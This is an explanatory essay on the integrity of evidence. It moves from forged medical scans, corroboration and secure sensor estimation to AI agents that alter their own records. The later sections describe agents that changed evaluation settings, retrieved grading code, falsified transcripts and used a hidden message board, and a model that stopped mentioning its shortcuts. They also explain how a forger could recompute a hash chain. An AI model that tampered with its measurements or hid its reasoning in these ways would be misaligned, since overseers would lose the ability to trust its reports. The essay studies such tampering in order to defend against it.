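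The FDA explains what it expects from device manufacturers in its current final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026). The guidance treats integrity as part of authenticity, one of its security objectives. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that it replaced a June 2025 version mainly to match new rules on how manufacturers manage quality. The testing organisation NSF found that the substantive security requirements had not changed.

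A scanner maker could give the FDA good evidence of security without signing every image. The requirement applies only when a manufacturer submits a device for review, so it does little about older scanners that hospitals already own, which may stay in use for many years.

The HIPAA Security Rule covers hospitals. A digital signature could serve as the rule's integrity check, but a hospital can choose another method.

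McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* reports that, as recently as September 2025, the government expected to finish the now-delayed rule revision in May 2026. Hospitals had objected to the cost. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that the proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments and that more than 100 health systems and other groups sent a letter asking the health department to withdraw it. A consultant told the compliance news service GRIP that small and rural providers lacked the staff and money to make the changes in the 240 days allowed.

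The best-known parts of the proposal are mandatory encryption, stronger login checks and regular security tests. These would make it harder for an intruder to reach a scan but wouldn't help a radiologist recognise an altered one, so a hospital that wants signed scans will probably have to ask its suppliers for them.

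## Checking one source against another

Most hospitals don't sign their scans, but a doctor who doubts one can still check it against evidence from outside the file. This is called *corroboration*, and it can work even against a flawless forgery, because adding a nodule to an image doesn't change the patient's lung. It can also catch some deceptions that a valid signature can't, such as a healthy brother taking the patient's place in the scanner. How well it works depends on how independent the second source is of the first.

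### One nodule and six checks

Suppose a CT scan shows a 12 mm solid nodule in a man's right lung. According to *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a clinical review, about a quarter of chest CT scans show a nodule, and about 95% of nodules are benign. For a single solid nodule larger than 8 mm, the Fleischner Society (2017), which publishes chest imaging guidelines, advises doctors to consider another CT, a PET/CT scan or a tissue sample at three months.

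Looking at earlier scans costs almost nothing. The review reports that malignant solid nodules take 400 days or less, on average, to double in volume. Volume grows with the cube of the diameter, so a nodule that measures d today and doubles in volume every T days had, t days ago, a diameter of

d × 2^(−t / 3T)

If T is 400 days, the man's nodule would have measured about 9.7 mm a year ago. Even if T is 100 days, it would have measured about 5 mm. If last year's scan shows nothing there, an ordinary cancer is unlikely, and the doctor should consider an infection, a mix-up or a forgery. An older scan can also expose an erased nodule, but less reliably, because some nodules caused by inflammation disappear within three months and the doctor may take the disappearance as good news.

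A repeat CT on another machine the same day would expose an injected nodule, unless the forger altered the new scan too. The guideline calls for the repeat scan after three months, which gives a real nodule time to grow. If the nodule is missing by then, the doctor will probably conclude that it healed and never discover the forgery.

A PET/CT scan combines a new CT with a map of where the body takes up a radioactive form of sugar, which many cancers absorb strongly. A forged nodule would show no uptake, but some real nodules don't either. According to the review, PET can miss cancers smaller than 8 mm and a type called carcinoid, and infections can cause false positives. The new CT is therefore the better test for forgery, even though PET uses different physics.

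Blood test results reach the doctor through a laboratory, so someone who can alter images may be unable to alter those results. Blood tests are the least useful source for checking an image, though. They may change a doctor's estimate of whether a nodule is malignant, but they can't show whether the nodule exists.

Doctors take biopsies with a needle through the chest wall or an instrument passed down the airways. They usually guide the needle with new CT images, which would normally show no nodule to aim at. If the doctor took a sample anyway, a healthy result would arouse little suspicion. In *Resource Utilization and Timeliness of Care*, a study of nodules found by chance, about half of the needle biopsies and two-thirds of the airway examinations were in patients who did not have cancer.

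The last check uses the scanner's copy of the scan. Control workstations often keep recent scans before deleting them to free up space. Software could compare that copy with the file in the PACS, without exposing the patient to more radiation. The comparison would reveal any change made after the scan left the workstation, but not a change made on the workstation beforehand.

| Check | Injected nodule | Erased nodule | What the check may share with the forged file |
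|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier scans | Suspicious if the nodule is too large to be new | Suspicious if an older scan shows it | The archive |
| Repeat CT | The nodule is missing | The nodule is visible, but nobody orders the scan | The scanner, workstation and archive |
| PET/CT | The nodule is missing and there is no uptake | The nodule is visible, but nobody orders the scan | The archive |
| Blood tests | Little help | Little help | Usually only the patient's name and number |
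| Biopsy | There is nothing to aim at | Nobody orders the biopsy | Perhaps the scanner that guides the needle |
| Scanner's own copy | The two files differ | The two files differ | The workstation |

Any new image of the right patient can also reveal that a scan belongs to someone else or is an old one presented as new. The checks in the table are much less likely to catch erased nodules. For a patient with no earlier scans, comparing the file with the scanner's copy is the only one likely to catch a removal, because it can run automatically on every file.

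### What independence means

Two sources are *independent* if learning that one is corrupt doesn't change the probability that the other is. If A is the event that the first source is corrupt and B the event that the second is, independence means that

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

If two sources are each corrupt 1% of the time, and independently of each other, both are corrupt at the same time 0.01% of the time. Now suppose that data from both sources passes through one server and that all the corruption happens there, so whenever one is corrupt, the other is too. Each source is as reliable as before, but both are now corrupt at the same time 1% of the time, which is a hundred times as often.

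Most real pairs fall between these extremes. Suppose an attacker controls the shared server 0.2% of the time, and separate causes account for the rest of each source's 1% failure rate. Both sources then fail together about 0.21% of the time, almost always because of the server. Adding a third source on the same server would reduce the chance that all three fail together only to 0.20%. Moving one of the original two to a different server would help far more.

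Even the 0.01% is too optimistic for deliberate attacks, because it treats corruption as random. Someone who has forged a man's CT scan has a good reason to forge the repeat scan as well. The number of separate break-ins the forger would need is often a more useful measure. One is enough to forge scans from two scanners that share an administrator's password, but forging a scan and the findings of a pathologist who examines a tissue sample at another hospital probably takes at least two.

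By this standard, a radiologist and an AI model that read the same file are two readers of one source. If 1% of a hospital's files contained injected cancers as convincing as those in the 2019 lung experiment, the radiologist and the model would both report a false cancer in nearly 1% of cases. Someone who took them for independent sources, each wrong 1% of the time, would expect both to be wrong in only 0.01% of cases. The *data-processing inequality*, a general result in information theory, implies that if everything the readers know about the lung comes from the file, their combined opinions can't contain more information about the lung than the file does.

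### How many honest sources are enough?

When sources disagree, the overseer has to decide which to believe. Suppose five gauges measure the pressure in a tank, and the true pressure is 50. The three honest gauges show 49.9, 50.0 and 50.1, while an attacker makes the other two show 90. In order, the readings are

49.9, 50.0, **50.1**, 90, 90

The median, which is the middle reading, is 50.1. The average would be 66, and the attacker could push it as high as they liked. The median stays between the lowest and highest honest readings whatever the attacker chooses, because moving it outside that range would take three false readings and there are only two.

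If the attacker corrupts a third gauge, the readings might be

50.0, 50.1, **90**, 90, 90

and the median is 90. A cleverer rule wouldn't help. These readings are what the overseer would see if the pressure were 50 and three gauges were corrupt, but also what they would see if it were about 90 and two were corrupt. Without other evidence, nothing in the numbers tells the two situations apart.

Four gauges have the same problem if two are corrupt, since two readings of 50 and two of 90 are a tie. In general, if up to s sensors that measure the same quantity may be corrupt, the overseer needs at least 2s + 1 sensors to be sure of the right answer, which is called the *honest-majority* bound.

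Detecting a false reading takes fewer sensors than correcting it. If at most s sensors are compromised, any group of s + 1 includes at least one uncompromised sensor, so they can't all report the same seriously false value. For the man with the nodule, two separate scans are enough to reveal a mismatch if one is forged, but it takes a third source to settle which is right.

### The theorem for systems that change

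Real plants have sensors that measure different things, and their condition changes over time. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many corrupt sensors an overseer can tolerate in such a system. They describe the system's condition at time t by a list of n numbers, x(t), and the readings of its p sensors by y(t):

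x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

The matrix A describes how the condition changes from one step to the next, and C describes how the sensors respond to it. The attacker controls up to q sensors, the same ones at every step, and adds the errors e(t) to their readings. These errors can be any size for the corrupt sensors and are zero for the others. The overseer knows A and C but not which sensors are corrupt.

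Fawzi and colleagues proved that the overseer can always work out the true condition from T rounds of readings if, and only if, every nonzero z satisfies

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q

Here z is the difference between two possible conditions of the system. Each "supp" is the set of sensors on which that difference shows at one step, ∪ combines the sets, and the bars denote the number of sensors in the combined set. For any two possible conditions, more than 2q sensors must each give different readings at least once during the T rounds. If only 2q sensors differ, the overseer can face the same tie as with four gauges, because either condition could be the true one, with a different half of those sensors corrupt in each case.

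Any difference in pressure shows on all five gauges, so the overseer can tolerate two corrupt gauges (5 > 4) but not three (5 < 6). The theorem's guarantee can be weak even for a large plant if few of its sensors respond to a given fault. Suppose a chemical works has 100 sensors but only three respond to a leak in one pipe. The overseer can then be sure of recovering the true condition only if at most one sensor is corrupt.

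Fawzi and colleagues also showed that the number of compromised sensors a system can tolerate is always below half the total, and that collecting more than n rounds of readings never raises it. If A and C were chosen at random, the system would almost surely reach the highest number possible. But engineers don't design plants at random, and a plant with a sensor that responds to only one pipe may tolerate fewer.

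Finding the true condition can be difficult even when the theorem guarantees that the readings determine it. The overseer can look for the smallest set of corrupt sensors that would explain the readings, but this can become impractical when there are many sensors. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) presents cases in which a popular shortcut gave wrong answers, and describes a faster search that keeps the guarantee.

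*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents two methods that can succeed under certain conditions even when half or more of the sensors are corrupt. This is consistent with the bound, which concerns the worst possible attack. A milder attack could fail if, for example, the three corrupt gauges show 70, 80 and 90 while the two uncorrupted ones show 50, because the matching pair stands out. An overseer who relies on this assumes that the attacker won't make the false readings match.

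The overseer also has to estimate how many sensors an attacker could corrupt, because the theorem doesn't provide that number. Fawzi and colleagues count a sensor as corrupt if someone alters its data on the way to the overseer, and Shoukry and colleagues include malicious software on the computer that processes the readings. If all five gauges report through one computer and an intruder controls it, q is five and the median offers no protection.

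### False readings that agree

Many industrial systems look for bad data by testing whether readings are consistent with one another. This works well for broken sensors, which usually disagree with their neighbours, but an attacker can choose false readings that pass the check.

*False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) examines the software that estimates a power grid's condition from its meters. It shows that an attacker who knew the grid's configuration could introduce errors into the estimate without triggering the existing checks for bad measurements. The attack worked even when the attacker could reach only certain meters or had limited resources. The tests were simulations on standard model grids, so they don't establish how easily someone could attack a working grid. Even so, they show that passing a consistency check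 is weak evidence that readings are genuine if one attacker could have altered all the readings that matter.

The best-known real case is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that apparently targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Schneier's *More Stuxnet News* quotes a New York Times report that the program secretly recorded normal operations, then played the readings back to the plant's operators while it sent centrifuges out of control. Replayed readings can easily pass a consistency check because they were all true at the same moment in the past.

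Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) report in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but couldn't confirm it. These centrifuges often broke anyway, so the operators had an innocent explanation for the failures. Albright and colleagues inferred the damage from the reports of international inspectors, who recorded how many centrifuges were installed and running. Those counts presumably didn't depend on the operators' screens, which made them a separate source.

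### What a second look costs the patient

A repeat CT exposes the patient to more radiation. *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* (2025) estimates that the 20 million chest CT examinations in the United States in 2023 will eventually cause about 21,500 cancers, or one for every 930 examinations. The figure comes from a model and averages over patients of all ages. Low-dose scans, which doctors use to follow nodules, reduce exposure by 60% to 80%, according to *Navigating pulmonary nodules*. If the risk is proportional to the dose, low-dose scans would cause one cancer for every 2,300 to 4,700 scans.

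These risks are small for one patient but add up if a hospital responds to every alarm. In the earlier example of 100,000 scans, a good detector caught nine or ten forgeries and raised about 4,000 false alarms. Giving each of those 4,000 patients an ordinary chest CT would cause about four cancers, and low-dose scans would cause one or two. That is a lot of harm for exposing nine or ten forgeries, some of which later care would have corrected anyway.

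A biopsy is riskier, and no hospital should order one just to find out whether a file is authentic. *Updated Analysis of Complication Rates Associated With Invasive Diagnostic Procedures* compared patients who had invasive tests after lung screening with similar patients who hadn't. The tests added complications in 16.6% of cases, ranging from 9.2% for needle biopsies and similar sampling to 38.5% for chest surgery. Most weren't major. In *Baseline results from the Norwegian radiology-led lung cancer screening pilot*, eight of 31 needle biopsies led to a collapsed lung, though only one patient needed a chest drain. Biopsies through the airways cause fewer collapsed lungs, but according to the review they cost an average of $1,694 more than needle biopsies.

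False alarms about forgery would also add to the already large burden of false positives in medical screening. *Age-Based Screening for Lung Cancer Surveillance in the US* estimates that lung screening would lead to 3.3 million false positives and 260,000 invasive procedures for benign disease each year if 14.4% of eligible people took part.

The other drawback is delay. A cancer that doubles in volume every 400 days grows by about 17% in three months, and some grow faster. The review gives five-year survival as about 65% for early lung cancer and 10% for late disease. Waiting a few days for a second scan is unlikely to matter much, but a hospital that made every patient with a doubtful scan wait three months for another could do more harm than the forgers.

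### When a second source should be mandatory

A hospital should require a check when

probability that the evidence is false × harm the check would prevent > cost of the check, including any harm it does

Automatically comparing the scanner's copy with the archived file takes so few resources that it is worth doing for every scan, even if forgery is extremely rare. This should include scans that appear to show no cancer, because an attacker could have erased a cancer from them.

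Checks that involve the patient need a better reason, and the clearest is that doctors are about to do something irreversible based on one file. Most patients have a biopsy before cancer treatment, but there are exceptions. According to the review, surgeons may remove a nodule without a prior biopsy when cancer is almost certain, partly to avoid delay. In the Norwegian pilot, doctors diagnosed one cancer from its growth and a PET/CT scan because the patient's lungs were too weak for a biopsy. In *Independent Predictors Associated with Patient Refusal of Invasive Diagnostic Procedures*, 60 of 479 people with suspicious screening results refused invasive tests. Some patients like these may be treated based on images alone, so they have the most to gain from a second source.

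Even then, the risk of forgery alone may not justify another scan. If one scan in 10,000 were forged, as in the earlier example, the cancers caused by a compulsory low-dose CT before surgery would outnumber the forgeries it could find. The case for the rule depends on the other errors it would catch, such as a scan filed under the wrong patient or a nodule that has disappeared since the first scan. The case is also much stronger if the hospital can use evidence it already has. Many surgical patients have had a PET/CT or a second CT, and somebody only needs to confirm that it shows the same nodule and reached the surgeon by a different route. Hospitals could reserve extra scans for patients without such evidence and those with a particular reason to fear tampering.

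The rule has to specify what counts as a separate source, or busy staff could satisfy it by asking a colleague to open the same file. A scan from another hospital would usually qualify if the surgeon gets it directly and not through the archive under suspicion. The rule should also specify that if the two sources disagree, the default is to postpone the operation and get a third, because two sources alone can't show which one is wrong. In an emergency, when waiting is more dangerous than the small chance of a forgery, the surgeon should be free to operate.

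## When the monitored AI system can affect the record

An AI agent that writes software or runs experiments often works on the same computers that record its work, so it may be able to alter the record. Its overseer, which may be a person or another AI model, then judges the agent partly by evidence that the agent produced. In medical imaging, by contrast, the tumour can't alter the scan, so a forger must first gain access to the image.

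An agent can influence some forms of that evidence more than others. A log lists the commands the agent ran and what they returned, and a transcript covers the whole run, including the agent's messages. Test results show whether its program gave the right outputs. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called the *chain of thought*. An agent should have little influence over a log that a separate machine keeps. It has more over tests stored in a folder it can edit, and it writes its entire chain of thought.

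In *measurement tampering*, the system being measured makes the measurements look good without making the measured thing good. This overlaps with integrity attacks on evidence. An agent that rewrites a log entry to hide a failed test commits both, but one that writes a program to pass only the tests it expects commits only measurement tampering, because the record of the misleading result is accurate. Similarly, a scanner's image can be accurate even though the wrong brother was scanned.

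### The diamond in the vault

The best-known thought experiment about this problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't follow what all the machinery does. The system uses a model that predicts what the camera will show after any series of actions. The system searches many plans and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to a human judge.

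A plan that locks the door on a burglar leads to footage of a diamond on its pedestal. So does a plan that lets the burglar take the diamond and leaves the camera showing a false picture. The camera shows the diamond in both cases, so the owner's judgement can't separate them. The argument has four premises:

1. The owner approves a plan if the predicted footage looks good.
2. Some plans would make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there.
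3. The system searches widely enough to find such a plan, and nothing makes it prefer a plan that protects the diamond.
4. The owner can't recognise the tampering by reading the plan.

If all four hold, the system may choose a plan that loses the diamond, and the owner will approve it. The system can do this without any wish to deceive, just by searching for good footage as the owner asked.

The first premise describes how the owner set up the system, and the second is hard to dispute, since a burglar could hang a photograph in front of the lens. Most of the doubt concerns the third. A commenter in the online discussion of *ARC's first technical report* supports it by arguing that controlling an observation is easier than controlling the rest of the world. That is often true, but locking a door may be much easier than producing convincing false footage for an hour. Tampering becomes more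 attractive as the real task gets harder, and if the real task is impossible, tampering is the only way to get a good result.

The fourth premise assumes less than it seems to, because the owner doesn't need to understand how the theft happened. In the same discussion, Cotra explains that the burglar's technology could be beyond human comprehension, as long as people can still understand that the diamond is gone. Similarly, a radiologist doesn't need to know how someone forged a scan if she can find out that the nodule it shows isn't in the lung.

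### Objections to the vault argument

Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more cameras and have them watch one another, but they don't want to depend on this defense. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat it, and they consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect a diamond from the system that guards it. Under the honest-majority bound, a group of five cameras can tolerate two false ones, but a system that runs the whole building may be able to tamper with all five. A single camera on a separate network could then provide better evidence than those five combined.

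Christiano and colleagues are right to look for something better than cameras if the goal is a guarantee against any possible system. The objection to their view is stronger for the systems that companies run today, because these have limited abilities and a separate record can catch many of their attempts at forgery. Similarly, hospitals can't make forgery impossible, but they can make it require several break-ins.

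Another reply is that nobody should build a system that chooses plans its owner can't understand. Christiano and colleagues accept that this would avoid the danger, but they expect strong incentives to build such systems if they work well. That prediction about people and companies doesn't refute the reply, and an owner who can manage with a simpler guard should choose one.

Christiano and colleagues would prefer to question the predicting model. A model that predicts what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it must have used some information about the tampering. They imagine training a second part of the model, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using that information. People would train the reporter on simple cases where they already know the answer, and hope that its answers will stay truthful in cases they can't judge.

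However, two different reporters would pass this training. One translates the model's conclusions into human terms, while the other predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

| Case | A translator's answer | A human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple case, diamond present | Yes | Yes |
| Simple case, diamond visibly stolen | No | No |
| Stolen, with perfect false footage | No | Yes |

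The two differ only in the last row, and the trainers can't include that case in the training data because they would have to know about tampering that they can't detect. If the trainers make mistakes in the simple cases, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. Like a second reader of the same medical image file, the human simulator provides no independent check on whether the record was altered.

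Christiano and colleagues describe both the model and the human judge as *Bayes nets*, which are diagrams of how facts in the world affect one another's probability. Real neural networks are much messier, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a model could work as a Bayes net, so a training method that fails for one can't be relied on in general. That is a fair standard for a guarantee, though the thought experiment shows only that training could produce a dishonest reporter, not how often it would.

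The Alignment Research Center followed up its thought experiment with *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which uses the same vault and examines how the model arrives at its prediction. Normally, footage shows a diamond because a diamond is there. If the model predicts the same footage for some other reason, the prediction is suspicious even if nobody can identify that reason. Such a method would presumably raise false alarms, because harmless events can also be unusual.

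### The 2023 tests of tampering detectors

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets so that researchers could test the vault problem. Each example contains a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer hidden from the detector during training. In the *trusted* examples, the measurements always match the true answer. In the *untrusted* examples, the measurements are sometimes all "yes" when the true answer is "no", which Roger and colleagues call a *fake positive*.

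In a simple example from the set about computer programs, a program is supposed to add two numbers, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. A program that just doubles the first number passes both. The test results are accurate, but anyone who concludes from them that the program can add is wrong.

The detectors had to score real positives higher than fake ones, and Roger and colleagues measured their success with the AUC. The researchers started from language models they had trained to predict the measurements, on the theory that a model has to represent tampering internally to predict its effects.

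| Test set | What the measurements check | AUC for predicting single measurements | How the tampering detectors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault (short programs) | Three properties of the vault's contents | 0.97 | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Generated stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | 0.92 | The best method was far from perfect, and the simple ones failed |
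| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | 0.84 | Two methods beat the simple ones |
| Function correctness | Five to ten test cases for each program | 0.77 | The simple methods did better than the special ones |

The AUCs in the table measure how well the models predicted the measurements, not how well anything detected tampering. They matter because a model that can't predict the measurements probably has little useful information about tampering for a detector to extract. That may explain the poor results on function correctness, where even a model trained on the true answers did badly.

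Roger and colleagues also describe the results on the diamond set inconsistently. They write in their discussion that none of the methods performs nearly as well as a model trained on the true answers, but four do in their summary table. The safest conclusion is that these methods beat the simple ones.

One of the more successful methods used examples in which the measurements contradicted one another. If the vault's contents are as hard as a diamond but don't shine like one, something odd has probably happened. Roger and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise such cases, hoping it would also react when the tampering was complete and all the measurements agreed. It was the best method on the generated stories.

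This approach depends on tampering attempts that sometimes fail and leave traces. Two of the four test sets, text properties and function correctness, contain no strong evidence of failed tampering, so Roger and colleagues consider them much less realistic. A very competent tamperer might leave few failures to learn from, just as the simulated attacks on power grids produced false readings that agreed with each other.

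Some probes trained on the simple, trusted examples scored well below 0.5 on the harder, untrusted stories, so they rated fake successes above real ones. Some feature must have accompanied success in the simple stories but deception in the harder ones. A monitor that learns only from well-behaved agents could make the same kind of mistake.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers wrote the vault's tampering actions themselves and had GPT-4 generate the stories, so no AI system tampered with its own measurements. The detector models were small, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Fake positives made up 40% of the final test examples for the vault and for function correctness, so the results are weak evidence of how often the detectors would raise false alarms when fake positives are rare.

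### Tampering by real agents

By 2026, researchers could study agents that tampered without being told to. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in the preceding days, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale.

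The claim about evaluation settings relies on OpenAI's own account, because the investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did not cover the events of 19 July. METR could examine the earlier transcripts itself. OpenAI has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure, but it has some reason to describe one favourably.

These events support the third premise of the vault argument, at least when the real task is very hard. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that for 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. Those tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Giving an agent an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible might therefore prevent some tampering, and it would take much less work than building a new detector.

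Cheating can also distort a test result when the record itself is accurate. According to a July 2026 report by eWeek, a technology news site, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle tasks lasting 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure was beyond the range in which METR considers the test reliable. Evaluators can count cheating as failure only if they notice it, so every case they miss pushes the estimate up.

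Similar behaviour has appeared in several companies' models. A set of Anthropic case studies covers models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, and includes agents that altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript. Researchers choose case studies because they are interesting, so these show that the behaviour can happen but not how often.

### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

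An overseer can lose evidence even if nobody forges any. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that penalised a model for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning. During the run, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The overseer's loss is larger than those percentages suggest, because the model also seems to have taken more shortcuts. Google found that features of a solution associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If the shortcuts themselves increased in proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to

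126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

A monitor that relied on written admissions would have missed about four times as many cases. It would have found about 80 instead of 89, and might have reported that the problem was shrinking.

This was lost evidence rather than an integrity attack, because nobody changed or replaced a record to mislead. The developers' penalty made the model less likely to write certain things. If the model had omitted the shortcuts to mislead its overseer, the case would be closer to selective omission, but the figures don't show this intent.

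An investigator who suspected an attack would look for an altered file or an intruder and find neither. The remedy is to change how developers train the model. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The penalised run was small and wasn't part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

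Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to preserve written reasoning as evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines a model's ability to solve problems without writing anything down and its ability to control what its reasoning looks like, both of which make the reasoning less informative. Better basic training and some design changes improved the first ability. Training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, could increase the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

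*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reaches a similar conclusion: the institute's own tests of models before release show that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Two organisations with different interests therefore agree that monitoring is getting harder. Written reasoning is still well worth reading, since many of the agents in the July incident wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is becoming weaker evidence that an agent behaved well.

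### How a tamper-evident log works

No log can recover a thought that a model never wrote down, but a well-designed one can reveal whether somebody has changed an entry later. In a *tamper-evident log*, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the hash stored with entry n. Each hash therefore depends on the whole log up to that point.

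In a toy example, an agent tests its program five times, and the log records how many tests fail each time. Instead of using a real hash function, the logging software multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the new number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97, starting with a previous hash of 0. Later, someone changes the third entry from 5 failures to 0.

| Entry | Failures recorded at the time | Hash | Failures after the change | Recalculated hash |
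|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 14 | 1 | 61 |
| 5 | 3 | 46 | 3 | 31 |

For the original third entry, 10 × 20 + 5 = 205, and dividing by 97 leaves 11. After the change, the calculation gives 200, which leaves 6. The fourth and fifth entries are the same as before, but their hashes change because each includes the one before it. (This toy function would be easy to fool, since many different entries give the same remainder. A real log would use a function such as SHA-256.)

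If the forger changes only the entry, the stored hash of 11 no longer matches and the check fails. A more careful forger would also recalculate the last three hashes. The log would then be consistent, so nobody could detect the change from the log alone. To catch it, the overseer needs a copy of the original latest hash, 46, stored where the forger can't reach it. The altered log ends in 31, which doesn't match the copy.

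Storing a log's latest hash on a separate machine protects all the entries up to that point, however long the log is. If the machine receives a new hash once an hour, an agent could still rewrite the entries added since the last copy. More frequent copies shorten that period. The stored hash also reveals whether someone has cut entries it covers off the end of the log. The chain can't reveal this by itself, because the remaining entries still form a valid log.

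Now suppose the agent reports 0 failures when it first writes the third entry, although there were really 5. The chain then ends in 31, the separate machine stores 31, and every later check passes. The log accurately records what the agent reported, but the report was false. The same problem arises when a hospital signs a scan that has already been forged, or when a test result is accurate only because the agent changed the test.

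The program that writes the log should therefore observe the agent from outside and not depend on the agent's own account. The July incident gives some support for this. According to Redwood Research, whose researcher took part in METR's investigation, agents changed some logs they could reach, but the official transcripts came from a different source. The investigators did not see agents successfully edit that source during the period they studied, though the agents' access to OpenAI's systems grew later in the month.

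A signature adds evidence of who wrote an entry only if the agent can't use the signing key. None of these methods shows what an agent did through a channel the log doesn't cover. An overseer can compare the log with a separate record, such as the network's count of connections, to see whether anything is missing.

### Cameras in someone else's nuclear plant

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its cameras are inside plants that the inspected country runs. The country supplies the cameras' electricity, its staff work next to them every day, and it may have a strong motive to hide something.

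The IAEA can't stop a government from interfering with a camera in its own building, so it tries to make interference visible. It puts cameras in sealed housings that show signs if someone has opened them, and its newer cameras sign each image inside the housing. Inspectors also put seals on containers of nuclear material and later check whether anyone has broken or replaced the seals. This physical tamper evidence works on the same principle as the log.

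The inspectors don't rely on cameras alone. They also take samples and compare the operator's accounts with what they measure. The basic calculation is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure 88 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Measurement error may explain the difference, but even perfect video wouldn't remove it. To hide a large diversion, the country would have to falsify the accounts, the measurements and the images so that they all agreed.

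In December 2002 North Korea broke the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, then expelled the inspectors. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from some of its cameras, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. In both countries the agency knew it had lost surveillance, but it couldn't reconstruct what happened afterwards. Tamper evidence helped by turning a possible secret deception into an open dispute, but it didn't recover the missing evidence, and governments still had to decide how to respond.

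Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked the sites and material it had declared. The cameras and seals could have missed it even if they worked perfectly. This is a reason for people monitoring AI systems to look for unexpected channels as well as protect the expected logs. The message board that OpenAI's agents used in July, for instance, was in a service meant for distributing software packages.

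The nuclear precedent is more encouraging for hardware than for accounting. Uranium and plutonium don't appear from nowhere, so records of them have to balance, but an agent's messages and intentions have no such constraint. Computer time is perhaps the nearest equivalent. If a group of processors ran for 1,000 hours and the logs account for only 900, the overseer has a reason to investigate, although an agent could still misuse the logged hours.

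An AI developer also has some advantages over the IAEA. It controls the systems it monitors, so it can add a sensor without negotiating a treaty and stop an agent that disables a camera. But it may run thousands of agents at once, and they can work faster than a country's technicians.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets logging and security requirements for *high-risk* AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit decisions. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that provide the systems and the organisations that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors.

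These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

When the duties do apply, they will help more with ordinary record-keeping than with measurement tampering. Article 12 requires logs but doesn't require hash chains, outside copies or any other way to detect later changes. Article 15 focuses on attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and an agent that edits its own log is not a third party. A regulator might still argue that appropriate cybersecurity includes protecting logs from the system itself, and technical standards could make this explicit.

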